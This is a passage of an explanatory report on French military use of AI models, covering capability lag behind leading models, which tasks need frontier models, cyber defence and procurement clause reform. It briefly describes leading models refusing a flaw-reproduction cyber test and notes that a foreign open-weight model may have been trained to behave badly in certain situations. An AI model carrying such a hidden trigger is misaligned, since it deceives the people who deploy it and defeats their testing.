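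| Lag behind the leader | Tasks are shorter by a factor of | Task length if the leader manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stayed the same during the lag, and that a model six months behind on a general index is also six months behind on long tasks. METR's tasks are largely software work with answers a program can check, so the hours may not carry over to staff work. A commander would also want a model to succeed far more often than half the time, and every model could handle only shorter tasks at that success rate. Both the ratios and the hours are rough because they depend on the assumed doubling time, and the hours also depend on the assumed figure of 27.

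The same arithmetic applies to an installed model that stops receiving updates. It keeps its abilities, but at the assumed rate, the leading models can after a year complete tasks ten times as long as they could when the updates stopped.

### Which military tasks need the best model

The ministry gives up little by choosing Mistral for routine office work. Summarising a forty-page maintenance report takes a person an hour or two, and even a model a year behind the best ones could plausibly do it. Better scans or a list of army abbreviations would probably improve the summary more than a newer model would. Translation and routine letters are similar.

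A year's lag matters more on longer projects. If AMIAD wanted a model to rewrite an old logistics program, which might take an engineer three days, a model that can handle 27 hours of such work could attempt the whole job. With a model a year behind, someone would need to divide the job into many parts and check each one. Planning a naval mission could be a short or a long task, depending on how much of the plan the staff hand over at once. A robot in the Pendragon unit needs a model that reacts quickly and is small enough for the robot to carry.

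Having the best model matters most when an opponent has one too. In cyber defence, a side that finds a flaw first can fix it before the other side uses it. But models below the top of the rankings can also be dangerous. Epoch AI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Mistral calls Large 4 "effectively tied" with GLM 5.3 on a coding index.

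Large 4 beat the leading models on one cyber test, which requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. It scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. As Maier points out, such a result partly reflects the companies' refusal policies. But a refusal helps a military team defending a network no more than a failure does. Some governments can get American models with fewer safeguards, but the June order interrupted South Korea's access to one of them.

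France can use different models for different work. Its engineers could use a leading American model for work that contains no secrets and a Mistral model for the rest. They could also run a stronger Chinese open-weight model on a disconnected machine, but they would first have to consider whether its developer had trained it to behave badly in certain situations, which is very hard to rule out by testing.

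### The review of contract clauses

The forces depend mainly on French suppliers for applications, which raises the same problem that South Korean critics see in domestic vendor lock-in.

The arms procurement directorate (DGA) is trying to change this through its contracts. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2 November 2026) reported that the DGA had begun a sweeping review of its contract clauses. It wants to force suppliers to deliver open architectures so that start-ups and AMIAD could add AI to equipment built by large manufacturers. The head of the DGA, Patrick Pailloux, is behind the review. He used to run France's national cybersecurity agency, and RSIS interpreted his appointment as a move from experimenting with AI to making it secure and permanent.

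Suppose an armoured vehicle records engine faults in a format that only its manufacturer's software can read. A clause could require the manufacturer to publish the format and let approved programs read the records. AMIAD could then use a Mistral model to look for early signs of failure in the records, and later replace that model with a better one without buying a new vehicle system. Arcadia, the command system, is based on the same principle.

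Openness has drawbacks. Manufacturers that lose exclusive maintenance work may charge more for the equipment, and every new connection gives an attacker another way in. Someone also has to test each combination and take responsibility when two companies' products fail together. The clauses would be easiest to impose in new contracts, but the forces will use many of their existing ships and aircraft for decades.

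The review is aimed at dependence on arms manufacturers, most of them French, and it is unclear whether it will affect the framework agreement with Mistral. The review could also slightly reduce dependence on Nvidia if the new clauses required AI software to run on more than one make of processor, though for now the main alternative is also American.
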